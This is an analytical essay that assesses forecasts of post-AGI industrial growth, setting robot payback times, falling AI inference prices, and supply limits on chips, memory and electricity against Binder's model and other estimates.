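Binder's claim that construction delays slow growth without stopping it is well supported. In a simple economy where everything takes L years to come into use, the growth rate is

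**g = r × e^(−g × L)**

where r is the rate without delays. With r at 0.79, Binder's figure for factories running day and night, a one-year delay raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. Even a two-year delay raises it only to about 1.9.

Binder's claim about costs is less accurate. He writes in the essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in the tables of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the same increase cuts the growth rate by about 40 percent. The doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years with factories used as they are now, or from 0.9 to 1.5 years with factories running day and night. These figures leave out delays and consumption. An economy that doubles every two years would still be growing far faster than any in history, but robots would take noticeably longer to become common.

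The yearly doubling also applies to an economy already rebuilt for growth, in which machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent in the United States today. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the path from the present economy. With factories running day and night, the United States would have about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. If those 20 million robots worked every hour of the year at human speed, they would supply about 175 billion hours of work, roughly 2 percent of the hours that people work worldwide. With construction delays included, energy production would double in about four years and double again roughly two years later.

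Those years begin when AI and robots can do all the work, the research is finished, and the automated methods are mature. Binder says that learning to use the methods would add time and that automation before AGI would save some.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that better production methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. It considers removing the offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems that exist only for human workers, using cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returning to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. The first change alone gives a doubling time of about nine months. The paper treats the rest of the gain as more speculative.

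### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a worker paid $30 an hour. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, the robot would do about $263,000 of work. Binder leaves out running costs and assumes that the robot works as fast as a person.

The next table changes these assumptions one after another. A price of $130,000 is closer to what humanoids cost now. Maintenance follows Todd's rule of a third of the purchase price each year, and electricity costs 3 cents an hour. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last three rows are alternatives to one another.

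| Case | Earnings after running costs, per year | Time to repay the price |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| Robot costs $130,000 | $262,800 | 6 months |
| It works at half a person's speed | $131,400 | 12 months |
| Maintenance and electricity | $87,800 | 18 months |
| Computation at $2.50 an hour | $65,900 | 2 years |
| Computation at $5 an hour | $44,000 | 3 years |
| Computation at $10 an hour | $200 | More than 600 years |

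The $2.50 is the bulk hourly price of one H100 chip used in earlier examples, and the $10 is Todd's starting figure. If the robot lasts three years, the owner recovers the money only if computation costs less than about $5 an hour. The figures in the table are for a robot that never stops to charge. If it worked only two thirds of the time and its running costs fell in proportion, every payback time would be 50% longer.

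A robot that pays for itself in two years is still a good investment. Over a three-year life, it would return about 24 percent a year, which would attract plenty of buyers. The payback time would also shrink quickly if the price fell as Binder expects. At $30,000, the same half-speed robot would pay for itself in about four months with computation at $2.50 an hour, or in 11 months at $10.

This robot is close to Binder's tenfold-cost case. It takes two half-speed robots at $130,000 each to replace one human-speed robot, so the bodies cost $260,000 instead of his $30,000. Computation costs $2.50 an hour for each robot, or $5 per human-equivalent hour, compared with about 70 cents on his figures. His slower doubling times are therefore more relevant to the first generation of capable robots.

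Bara's figure of 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s for physical work is 280 times what Binder assumes, far beyond that case. In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that a thousandfold increase in computing costs "could be a strong drag on economic growth", but he expected them to fall quickly. In the essay, he avoids the problem by defining AGI as AI that does human work "at a competitive cost". This definition is close to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call transformative AGI, and by using it he assumes an answer to their main question.

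A short payback time is also better evidence of demand than of supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that outside investors could pay for new robots faster than existing robots earn money. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories could build robots.

### Would human-level AI be able to control robots?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require understanding space and how objects move. As for the hardware, people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and have used similar machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

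These examples are good evidence that a skilled operator can do a lot with crude hands. But in every case the operator was a person, with a human sense of movement. An animator can spend a day on a few seconds of motion, while a robot has to react in real time, for example to catch a falling cup. An AI could therefore be excellent at remote work and still be slow or clumsy at controlling a robot.

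The other two estimates don't rely on this step. Forethought expects manual work to be automated later than office work, and Todd only asks what would happen if robots became good enough. If they are right to treat the two kinds of work separately, the years in Binder's model should be counted from when robots become skilful, which could be well after AI has taken over office work.

Binder answers the related objection that some tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds if the freed workers can learn the task quickly and if it takes only a twentieth of the labour. If it takes a fifth, production could grow only fivefold, but that would still allow two doublings, enough to make robots much more common than they are today.

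The likelihood of full automation is a separate question. Vasco Grilo, who shared the podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

### Scarce parts inside broad industries

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates what a robot factory buys by combining four existing industries, weighted 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. His tables have no entry for strain wave gears, roller screws or force sensors, so when machinery output doubles in the model, the supply of gears doubles too. The data on factory equipment cover only about 70 broad groups, and each of the 398 industries takes the average for its group. In the model, a company that grinds precision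 gears therefore needs as much equipment per dollar of output as one that makes tractors.

A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same problem for advanced chips, arguing that their production is too complex to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the economy's capital and that a larger industry could make up for long waiting times. He acknowledged that he hadn't investigated the issue in detail and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden in his data inside a larger industry.

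Binder's answer is stronger for the long run than for the first few years. Because gears and sensors are a small part of total output, a rich and fast-growing economy could easily pay ten times the normal price for them. But making and testing more of them takes time even when prices are high, so a shortage of these parts could keep robots rare for several years after AGI without changing the growth rate he calculates.

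Rare-earth magnets are a similar case. Binder estimates that mining dysprosium, which keeps magnets strong in hot motors, would take four times as much equipment per tonne in an economy five times as large as today's. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times the mass they want. He proposes doing this and storing or discarding the rest, which is affordable because mining is such a small part of the economy. But in his model of the transition, all the extra production happens in the United States, which would first have to build its own separation and magnet plants, since most are now in China.

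## Is machine work getting cheap fast enough?

Todd expects the computation behind a robot to become almost free within six years, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect better hardware to make it only 10 to 100 times cheaper over two decades. They are partly describing different trends. Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms do the same job with less computation. These gains and competition between sellers lower the price of any ability AI already has, but the most capable AI available costs more to run each year.

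### Chips and algorithms

Hardware progress is the slowest of these trends. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, halving about every two years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a long-run growth rate in computing power per dollar of about 1.5 times a year over six decades. As a rough check, Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026 show that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before.

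None of this overturns the hardware forecast of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which starts from a gain of about 1.3 times a year.

Algorithms have improved faster. Researchers usually measure this by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation later developers need to train a model that reaches it. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader method. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, become too easy within a few years, so the paper puts the abilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Genewein and colleagues give the resulting estimate as about sixfold a year.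 Ho and colleagues describe their results as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Over five years, however, a threefold annual gain compounds to about 240-fold, and a sixfold gain to about 7,800-fold.

These figures are for training, but a robot's hourly cost depends on inference. A better training method might halve the computation needed to produce the same large model without changing the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimated the gain in inference efficiency separately. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. After removing the part of the price decline due to cheaper hardware, they found a gain of about threefold a year.

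As support, they cite energy-use experiments that found a 3.1-fold gain on the same hardware. But that gain took from 2023 to 2025, so the annual rate is closer to 1.8-fold. Threefold a year is a reasonable central figure for language models, though the evidence for it is thin.

### The price of a fixed ability

Buyers care about the price of getting a job done, which reflects chips, algorithms and profit margins together. In 2025, Epoch AI took many scores on six benchmarks, found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, and fitted a trend to the prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $37.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in 21 months. Across all the scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

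The highest of these rates are a poor guide to the future. The fastest declines began only in 2024, and the analysis used only 36 prices. It also left out reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, because the price per token is a weak measure of the cost of an answer that uses thousands of tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used on the whole benchmark. They took the prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation:

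**log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time**

The score is on a stretched scale, so going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. The value of c gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90 percent interval | Yearly fall, all models |
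|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

Repairing software is the closest of the three to paid work, but it has the weakest evidence. The estimate for the best-value models uses 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost. The rate of decline also varies widely with the level of performance. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. New abilities seem to get cheaper much faster than older ones, which gives some reason to hope that the first AGI will quickly become affordable, but also suggests that the rapid fall in cost doesn't last.

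Some of the decline comes from sellers cutting their profit margins, which they can't do indefinitely. On the mathematics problems, the cost fell 11.7-fold a year across all the best-value models but only 4.7-fold among the open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to competition. On the science questions, the two rates were close, at 5.3-fold and 4.6-fold a year.

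The newest estimate, from Epoch AI in September 2026, is similar, with prices falling 13-fold per year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the underlying study as covering the period since 2023 and using the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

### Why list prices fall more slowly

Zhu measured something closer to an official price index and found a much slower decline. The data combine 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 text and code models with a capability score estimated from many benchmarks at once. Zhu then fitted an equation of this form:

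**log(price per token) = a + b × capability + d(month)**

Here b measures how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model, and d(month) measures how the price of a model of fixed capability changes from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year, or about 1.7-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores and choosing the benchmarks behind them give central estimates between 29 and 59 percent a year.

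The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7 percent a year. Nearly all the improvement came when developers released better models at about the same price as older ones. Half of the total decline occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026, although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest one.

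*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These rates are close to Zhu's, but Du's tiers do not hold ability constant as Zhu's index does, because a mid-tier model in 2026 is much better than one from 2023.

Part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold arises because the studies follow different models. Zhu gives every listing on the market similar weight, whether or not anyone buys it. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, a similar index fell about 7-fold, and about 21-fold when popular models counted for more. But the choice of models can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI does, and its price fell only 1.6-fold a year for the middle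 level and 2.3-fold for a higher one.

Token prices also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell about ninefold, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

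Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data can't show whether it is rising or falling. The main method gives three central estimates, which range from a fall of 38 percent a year to a rise of 120 percent, and every interval includes no change. The token counts all come from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume they also applied to earlier months. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, so they neither confirm nor contradict it. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper for lack of evidence.

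### Why the best AI keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The upward trend is clear enough, though only five to seven models in their data held the record on each benchmark.

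Record scores can cost more even as inference gets cheaper, because record-setting models use far more computation. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Reasoning models encourage this spending because, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out, they do better on many tasks the more a user pays to run them.

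Progress depends more on higher spending on some benchmarks than on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, models improved only about half as fast on the science questions. Spending made much less difference on mathematics and software.

The first AGI will by definition be the most capable AI of its day, so its launch price will follow the rising trend for the most capable systems. The price of the same abilities will then follow the falling trend. Whether AGI is affordable therefore depends on how expensive it is at first and how quickly developers can reproduce its abilities more cheaply.

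### AI agents compared with software engineers

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on software tasks and records how long people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to compare the cost of agents with wages. The chart shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending on computation. Ord divided the cost of a task at the time horizon by the hours a person would need, to get an approximate cost per human-equivalent hour. A software engineer costs about $120 an hour on the same chart.

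Ord's figures cover all attempts, half of which fail. The last column of this table therefore doubles the cost of the agents to give the cost per hour of completed work. This assumes that spotting a failure costs nothing.

| Worker and task | Cost per hour of work attempted | Cost per hour of work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4, near its longest tasks | $13 | $26 |
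| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | $80 |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $700 |
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |

In 2025, agents were already much cheaper than engineers on shorter tasks, but some cost as much as an engineer or more on tasks near the limit of their ability. Ord found that agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, and concluded that practical use would fall further behind METR's headline trend.

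The evidence for this is modest, as Ord says. The chart covers only a handful of models, and METR was still estimating OpenAI's prices from those of an older model, so the figures for GPT-5 and o3 may be several times too high. But the figures leave out the cost of having a person check the work, and for some jobs a failed attempt does more harm than no attempt.

Epoch AI replies that each of these models was among the best when it came out, so the comparison measures every ability when it is most expensive. It estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. At these rates, o3's cost would fall from $700 an hour to an engineer's $120 in about 9 to 13 months. This answers the claim that high costs are lasting, but Ord is still right that a new ability may be too expensive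 to use when it first appears.

### How long until $25 an hour?

The wait depends on the size of the gap and the yearly decline:

**years to wait = ln(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)**

An AGI that first costs $1,000 an hour would have to become 40 times cheaper to meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's limit of $25 an hour. One that needs 10^21 FLOP/s, the higher of their two estimates for the brain, would have cost about $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips, or about 100,000 times the limit.

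| Yearly fall | What the rate represents | From $1,000 to $25 | From $2.5 million to $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Hardware only, doubling every two years | 11 years | 33 years |
| 1.7 times | Zhu's central estimate for list prices | 7 years | 23 years |
| 4 times | Hardware and algorithms together | 2.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 10 times | Upper end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues | 1.6 years | 5.0 years |
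| 13 times | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |

The fourfold rate comes from Genewein and colleagues, who combine yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware and three times in algorithms, then round down. They leave out any effect of competition on prices.

Prices have fallen 40-fold several times. The largest fall in Epoch AI's 2025 data was a little over 800-fold, when the price of matching GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge went from $60 to $0.07 per million tokens in just under three years. Closing a gap of five orders of magnitude would take a fall about 100 times larger than that, so the short waits in the last column are much less certain than those for the 40-fold gap.

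Even so, the software trend casts serious doubt on the most pessimistic forecast. An AGI that needs 10^20 FLOP/s and appears in 2038 would cost $6,600 an hour to run on the chips that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders project. If algorithms then improved threefold a year and chips not at all, the cost would fall to $25 an hour in about five years, around their 2043 deadline. Their 60 percent chance that AGI needs 10^20 FLOP/s or more is therefore hard to reconcile with efficiency gains like those of recent years, unless AGI arrives very late or the gains stop.

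The same formula shows what happens if each new ability costs more at launch than the one before, as Ord fears. Suppose launch costs rise threefold a year and the price of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year. An ability that launches a year later than another then takes ln 3 ÷ ln 10, or about half a year, longer to become affordable. Affordable AI would advance at about two thirds the speed of the best AI. If launch costs rose 18-fold a year, it would advance at a little under half the speed. In both cases, the delay would keep growing, but affordable AI would keep improving.

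The computing target for a robot must be lower than $25 an hour, because the body also costs money. If $5 an hour is left for computation, the cost must fall 200-fold from $1,000 an hour. That would take 15 years through hardware improvements alone, 3.8 years if the cost fell fourfold a year, and 2.3 years if it fell tenfold a year.

Scarce chips could interrupt the decline, since customers pay the market rent for a chip, not the cost of making it. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Both would push rents up, though neither measures rents directly. If chip rents doubled and stayed there, the wait would grow by two years with hardware progress alone, by six months at the fourfold rate, and by less than four months at the tenfold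 rate.

### Will robot work follow the same trend?

All these prices are for text and code. Zhu leaves out models that generate images, audio or video, and Genewein and colleagues exclude robotics. A comparable series for robots would have to choose one physical job, such as emptying a dishwasher, and record the lowest cost of doing it each year at the same speed and success rate. This is difficult because robot developers usually publish success rates on tasks they choose themselves.

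Similar gains are plausible for robot models. Epoch AI credits much of the decline in the cost of language models to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and to software that runs models more efficiently. Both methods also work on robot models. Todd's assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year matches the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, so it is a fair guess if robot models improve as fast as language models.

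But a robot can't always use the cheapest computation, because it often can't wait for the result. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price that any provider offered, and cheap providers often save money by processing many requests together, which makes customers wait.

Speed and cost can also improve at different rates. Xu and colleagues cut the delay of π0.5 about ninefold, but their tuned version plans shorter batches of movement and must run five times as often. The computing time for each second of movement therefore fell by a little less than half, from 0.16 to 0.09 seconds. For a robot that needs quick reactions, much of the efficiency gain went into reacting faster rather than lowering computing costs.

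Distillation may have limits too. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents, however well they are distilled from a larger model, and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. These models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured price declines may somewhat overstate the real ones. Brittleness matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because trying again doesn't undo physical damage.

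Developers also need a model that can do a job before they can make a cheaper version of that model. Language developers have had a series of increasingly capable models to imitate. For most manual jobs, no model can do the work yet, so nobody knows what launch price the decline would start from.

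## Can enough chips, memory and electricity be produced?

Falling prices for computation won't help a robot maker that can't get chips. Five industries must grow to supply robots with computing, both on board and in data centres. Chip factories make processors, memory factories make DRAM, packaging plants join the two, builders put the chips into data centres, and utilities provide the power.

### Processors

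A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they cost about $400 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). In the United States, an advanced factory can take three years or more to build.

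If each robot carries one chip the size of an H100 and each wafer holds 50 chips, a million robots would need 20,000 wafers, about as many as Nvidia used in 2022. A hundred million robots would need 2 million wafers, roughly as many as went into all the world's most advanced chips that year. These figures ignore faulty chips, but they may still be too high because a robot could use a smaller chip.

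A factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month costs tens of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the*. Such a factory could make about 12 million H100-sized chips a year, so making 100 million robots a year, with one chip each, would take eight or nine factories. Their total cost would be small compared with the value of the work that 100 million capable robots could do.

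The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than the number of factories. By the rough estimates compared earlier, the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2023. Part of this growth came from better chips. AI companies could also take over wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers, because Nvidia started with only about 1 percent of the most advanced wafers. As AI's share rises, fewer wafers are left to take over, and growth depends more on new factories and on how fast ASML can deliver machines.

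### The memory shortage

Memory makers complain more openly of a shortage than any other makers in the supply chain. AI chips in data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. S&P Global (2026) reports that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that this ratio is rising. A memory maker that switches a production line to HBM therefore gives up more than three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains.

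Micron, the largest American memory maker, expects the industry to ship about 25 percent more DRAM in 2026, measured in bits. In August its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said demand was 50 percent above supply, according to TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026).

Micron has pushed back its forecast of when the shortage will end. In June, the company expected it to last well beyond 2026. On 30 September, Mehrotra said that 2027 and 2028 would be tighter than 2026 and that he couldn't see when supply would catch up, according to *美光电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Micron earns more if customers expect a long shortage, so this forecast deserves some suspicion. But customers have committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, to secure future supplies, which suggests that they expect a long shortage too.

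The opening dates of Micron's new DRAM factories help to explain the forecast:

| Site | Expected start |
|---|---|
| Idaho, first factory | Mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | End of 2028 |
| Japan, expansion | End of 2028 |
| New York, first factory | 2030 |

The Taiwanese date is for significant shipments, but the others are for the first wafers, and a new factory usually takes several more quarters after those to add much to supply. The limit Micron names most often is clean-room space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. A summary of Micron's June earnings call, published on the investment platform Moomoo, also lists long construction times, permits and a lack of skilled workers. Improving the manufacturing process used to be an easier way to get more bits from each wafer, but it now adds less.

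### How much memory would robots need?

In March 2026, Mehrotra said that an average car contained about 16 gigabytes (GB) of DRAM and that a car able to drive itself without supervision in some areas needed more than 300 GB. He expected humanoids to have computers as powerful as those in such cars, according to PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs, Micron says driverless cars and humanoid bots*. In September he put the figure for self-driving cars at more than 200 GB and again said humanoids would need a similar amount. The comparison comes from a company that sells memory, and news reports restated it as a firmer estimate of 200 GB per robot.

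Today's robot models need much less than Micron's 200 GB. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters, at the upper end of the usual range, takes up 28 GB. The 81-billion-parameter version of π0 that Jiang and colleagues considered would take up 162 GB, or 81 GB at 8 bits per parameter. The robot also needs some memory for camera images, recent events and its other software. 200 GB is therefore plausible for a much more capable robot.

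The next table compares robots' needs with the world's DRAM production, reportedly about 45 billion GB a year. That figure comes from a user's post on X, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced without giving a source for the number. If the true figure were half as large, every percentage in the table would double.

| Humanoids made per year | Share of DRAM at 96 GB each | Share of DRAM at 200 GB each |
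|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (estimated output in 2025) | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 21% | 44% |
| 1 billion | 213% | 444% |

TechSpot cites forecasts of 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030. At those volumes, robots would hardly affect the memory market. Even 100 million a year looks manageable with some warning. If memory production grows by 25 percent a year, one year's growth is about 11 billion GB, enough for 117 million robots at 96 GB each. The billion robots a year that Todd describes would need more than twice the world's present memory output.

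### Tesla's chips for Optimus

Tesla designs its own AI chips, and its decisions in late 2026 about AI5 and its successor, AI6, are the clearest case so far of the memory shortage affecting a humanoid. Telegraph India's *Tesla refocuses AI chip strategy, drops Dojo supercomputer development* reports that when Musk closed the company's separate project for training chips in August 2025, he said AI5 and AI6 would be excellent at inference and at least fairly good at training. Robots, cars and data centres would then all use the same chips.

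On 1 October 2026, Musk announced that Tesla had cut the memory planned for AI5 from 144 to 72 GB and for AI6 from 216 to 144 GB. He said this was the only way to get enough volume to produce Optimus and that it also saved a lot of money. He expected the cuts to have a negligible effect on the robot's performance, because memory bandwidth would stay the same and was more likely than capacity to limit performance.

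Within three days, Musk had raised AI5's memory to 96 GB. Tesla would otherwise have been the only buyer of the smallest version of that type of memory, according to IT之家's *马斯克改口*. A memory maker has little reason to reserve scarce production for a product with one customer, so a larger memory chip that other companies also buy can be easier to get.

On 22 November, Musk wrote that AI5 would go to Optimus and that Tesla's cars would stay on the older AI4, which he considered good enough for driving. Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) notes that in April he had promised AI5 to both Optimus and Tesla's training clusters. Musk had also said that the cost of the AI4 computer had roughly doubled because memory and storage prices had risen. Tesla was planning an improved car chip, AI4.5, but he announced that it would have 24 GB of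 memory instead of 32 GB, citing cost and limited bandwidth.

Ten days later, The Information reported that Tesla had scrapped AI4.5. After engineers switched to a different type of memory, the circuit board couldn't move data fast enough, according to UA.News' *Tesla reportedly cancels development of AI4.5 car chip*. Tesla was considering AI5 and AI6 for its cars after all, possibly in versions that use less power, according to CNA's *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports*. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Tesla had not confirmed its report or chosen a replacement chip.

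The October cuts are good evidence that a large company can struggle to secure memory for a robot it wants to mass-produce. A million robots with 144 GB each would need only about 0.3 percent of the world's DRAM, and cutting each robot to 96 GB would lower that share by 0.1 percentage points. However, Micron's customers have already committed to buying more than 75 percent of its 2027 output, which leaves less than 25 percent for a company that needs a large new supply. Tesla also wants AI5 for its data centres, so it has to buy more memory than its robots need.

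The memory shortage isn't limiting Optimus today. Tesla's AI5 chip isn't due to enter volume production until 2027, and Musk calls the robot's hand the main problem. 聯合新聞網's *特斯拉砍記憶體規格 衝刺人形機器人產量* reports that Tesla aims to make a million robots a year but has ordered parts for only about 5,000. Memory would become a serious limit only if Tesla solved its mechanical problems before the shortage ended.

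The cuts also don't prove that Micron overestimated how much memory a humanoid needs. Nobody has published a test comparing Optimus with 96 GB and with 144 GB, and Musk has an obvious interest in calling the difference negligible. According to UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, Tesla's driving computers have traditionally used two identical chips so one can take over if the other fails. If Optimus used two AI5 chips, it would have 192 GB, very close to Micron's figure.

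The AI4.5 problem is weaker evidence of scarcity. According to The Information, the immediate problem was bandwidth, an engineering fault that a larger supply of the same memory wouldn't fix. It could affect robots indirectly. Tesla makes more than a million cars a year, and if they need AI5 or AI6, they will compete with Optimus for the chips Musk reserved for the robot in November.

### Packaging and data centres

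HBM needs thousands of tiny connections to the processor to deliver data quickly. In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a base that contains these connections. Stacking the memory is difficult because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Micron expects a new HBM packaging plant in Singapore to start production in early 2027, and TSMC's planned Arizona complex includes two packaging plants alongside six chip factories.

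A shortage of advanced packaging would mainly make remote computing scarcer. Robots that do their computing on board are less exposed to it. AI5, for example, uses LPDDR5, a low-power memory similar to phone memory, which a manufacturer can mount on an ordinary circuit board.

Data centres are growing quickly, though some plans are much more believable than others. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk expects his companies to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of AI computing running by the end of 2026 and 13 gigawatts a year later. All the world's data centres used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt Stargate project and Meta's 5-gigawatt Hyperion were not expected to reach full capacity until the 2030s.

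A developer can put up a data centre in a year or two, but new high-voltage lines and substations often take several years because of permits, land rights and long waits for large transformers. Some developers avoid this delay by installing gas turbines on site, but turbines are also in short supply, and the power they generate usually costs more than grid power.

### Electricity for 100 million robots

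The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and projects that they will use about 945 TWh in 2030 (cited in Sharma, 2026, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*). Growth at that rate, about 15 percent a year, would put 2025 use at about 475 TWh.

Suppose each of 100 million robots keeps one kilowatt of remote computing busy all year:

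**100 million × 1 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 TWh**

This is nearly twice the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. The total depends heavily on the assumption of one kilowatt per robot. Sharma estimates that real AI systems perform about 10^12 FLOP per joule of electricity, so 10^15 FLOP/s takes one kilowatt. The table applies the same efficiency to other estimates of how much computing a robot needs.

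| Computation per robot | Where the figure comes from | Power per robot | 100 million robots, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s | Tuned π0.5, replanning as often as possible | 0.06 kW | 53 TWh |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Binder's assumption | 1 kW | 876 TWh |
| 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | DreamZero, using two processors at full speed | 5 kW | 4,380 TWh |
| 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Bara's figure for physical work | 280 kW | 245,000 TWh |

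The electricity use in the last row exceeds humanity's total energy use, which is about 175,000 TWh a year. If Bara were right about the computation, electricity alone would rule out 100 million robots until chips or algorithms became far more efficient. The electricity use in the first row would add only slightly to the load of existing data centres.

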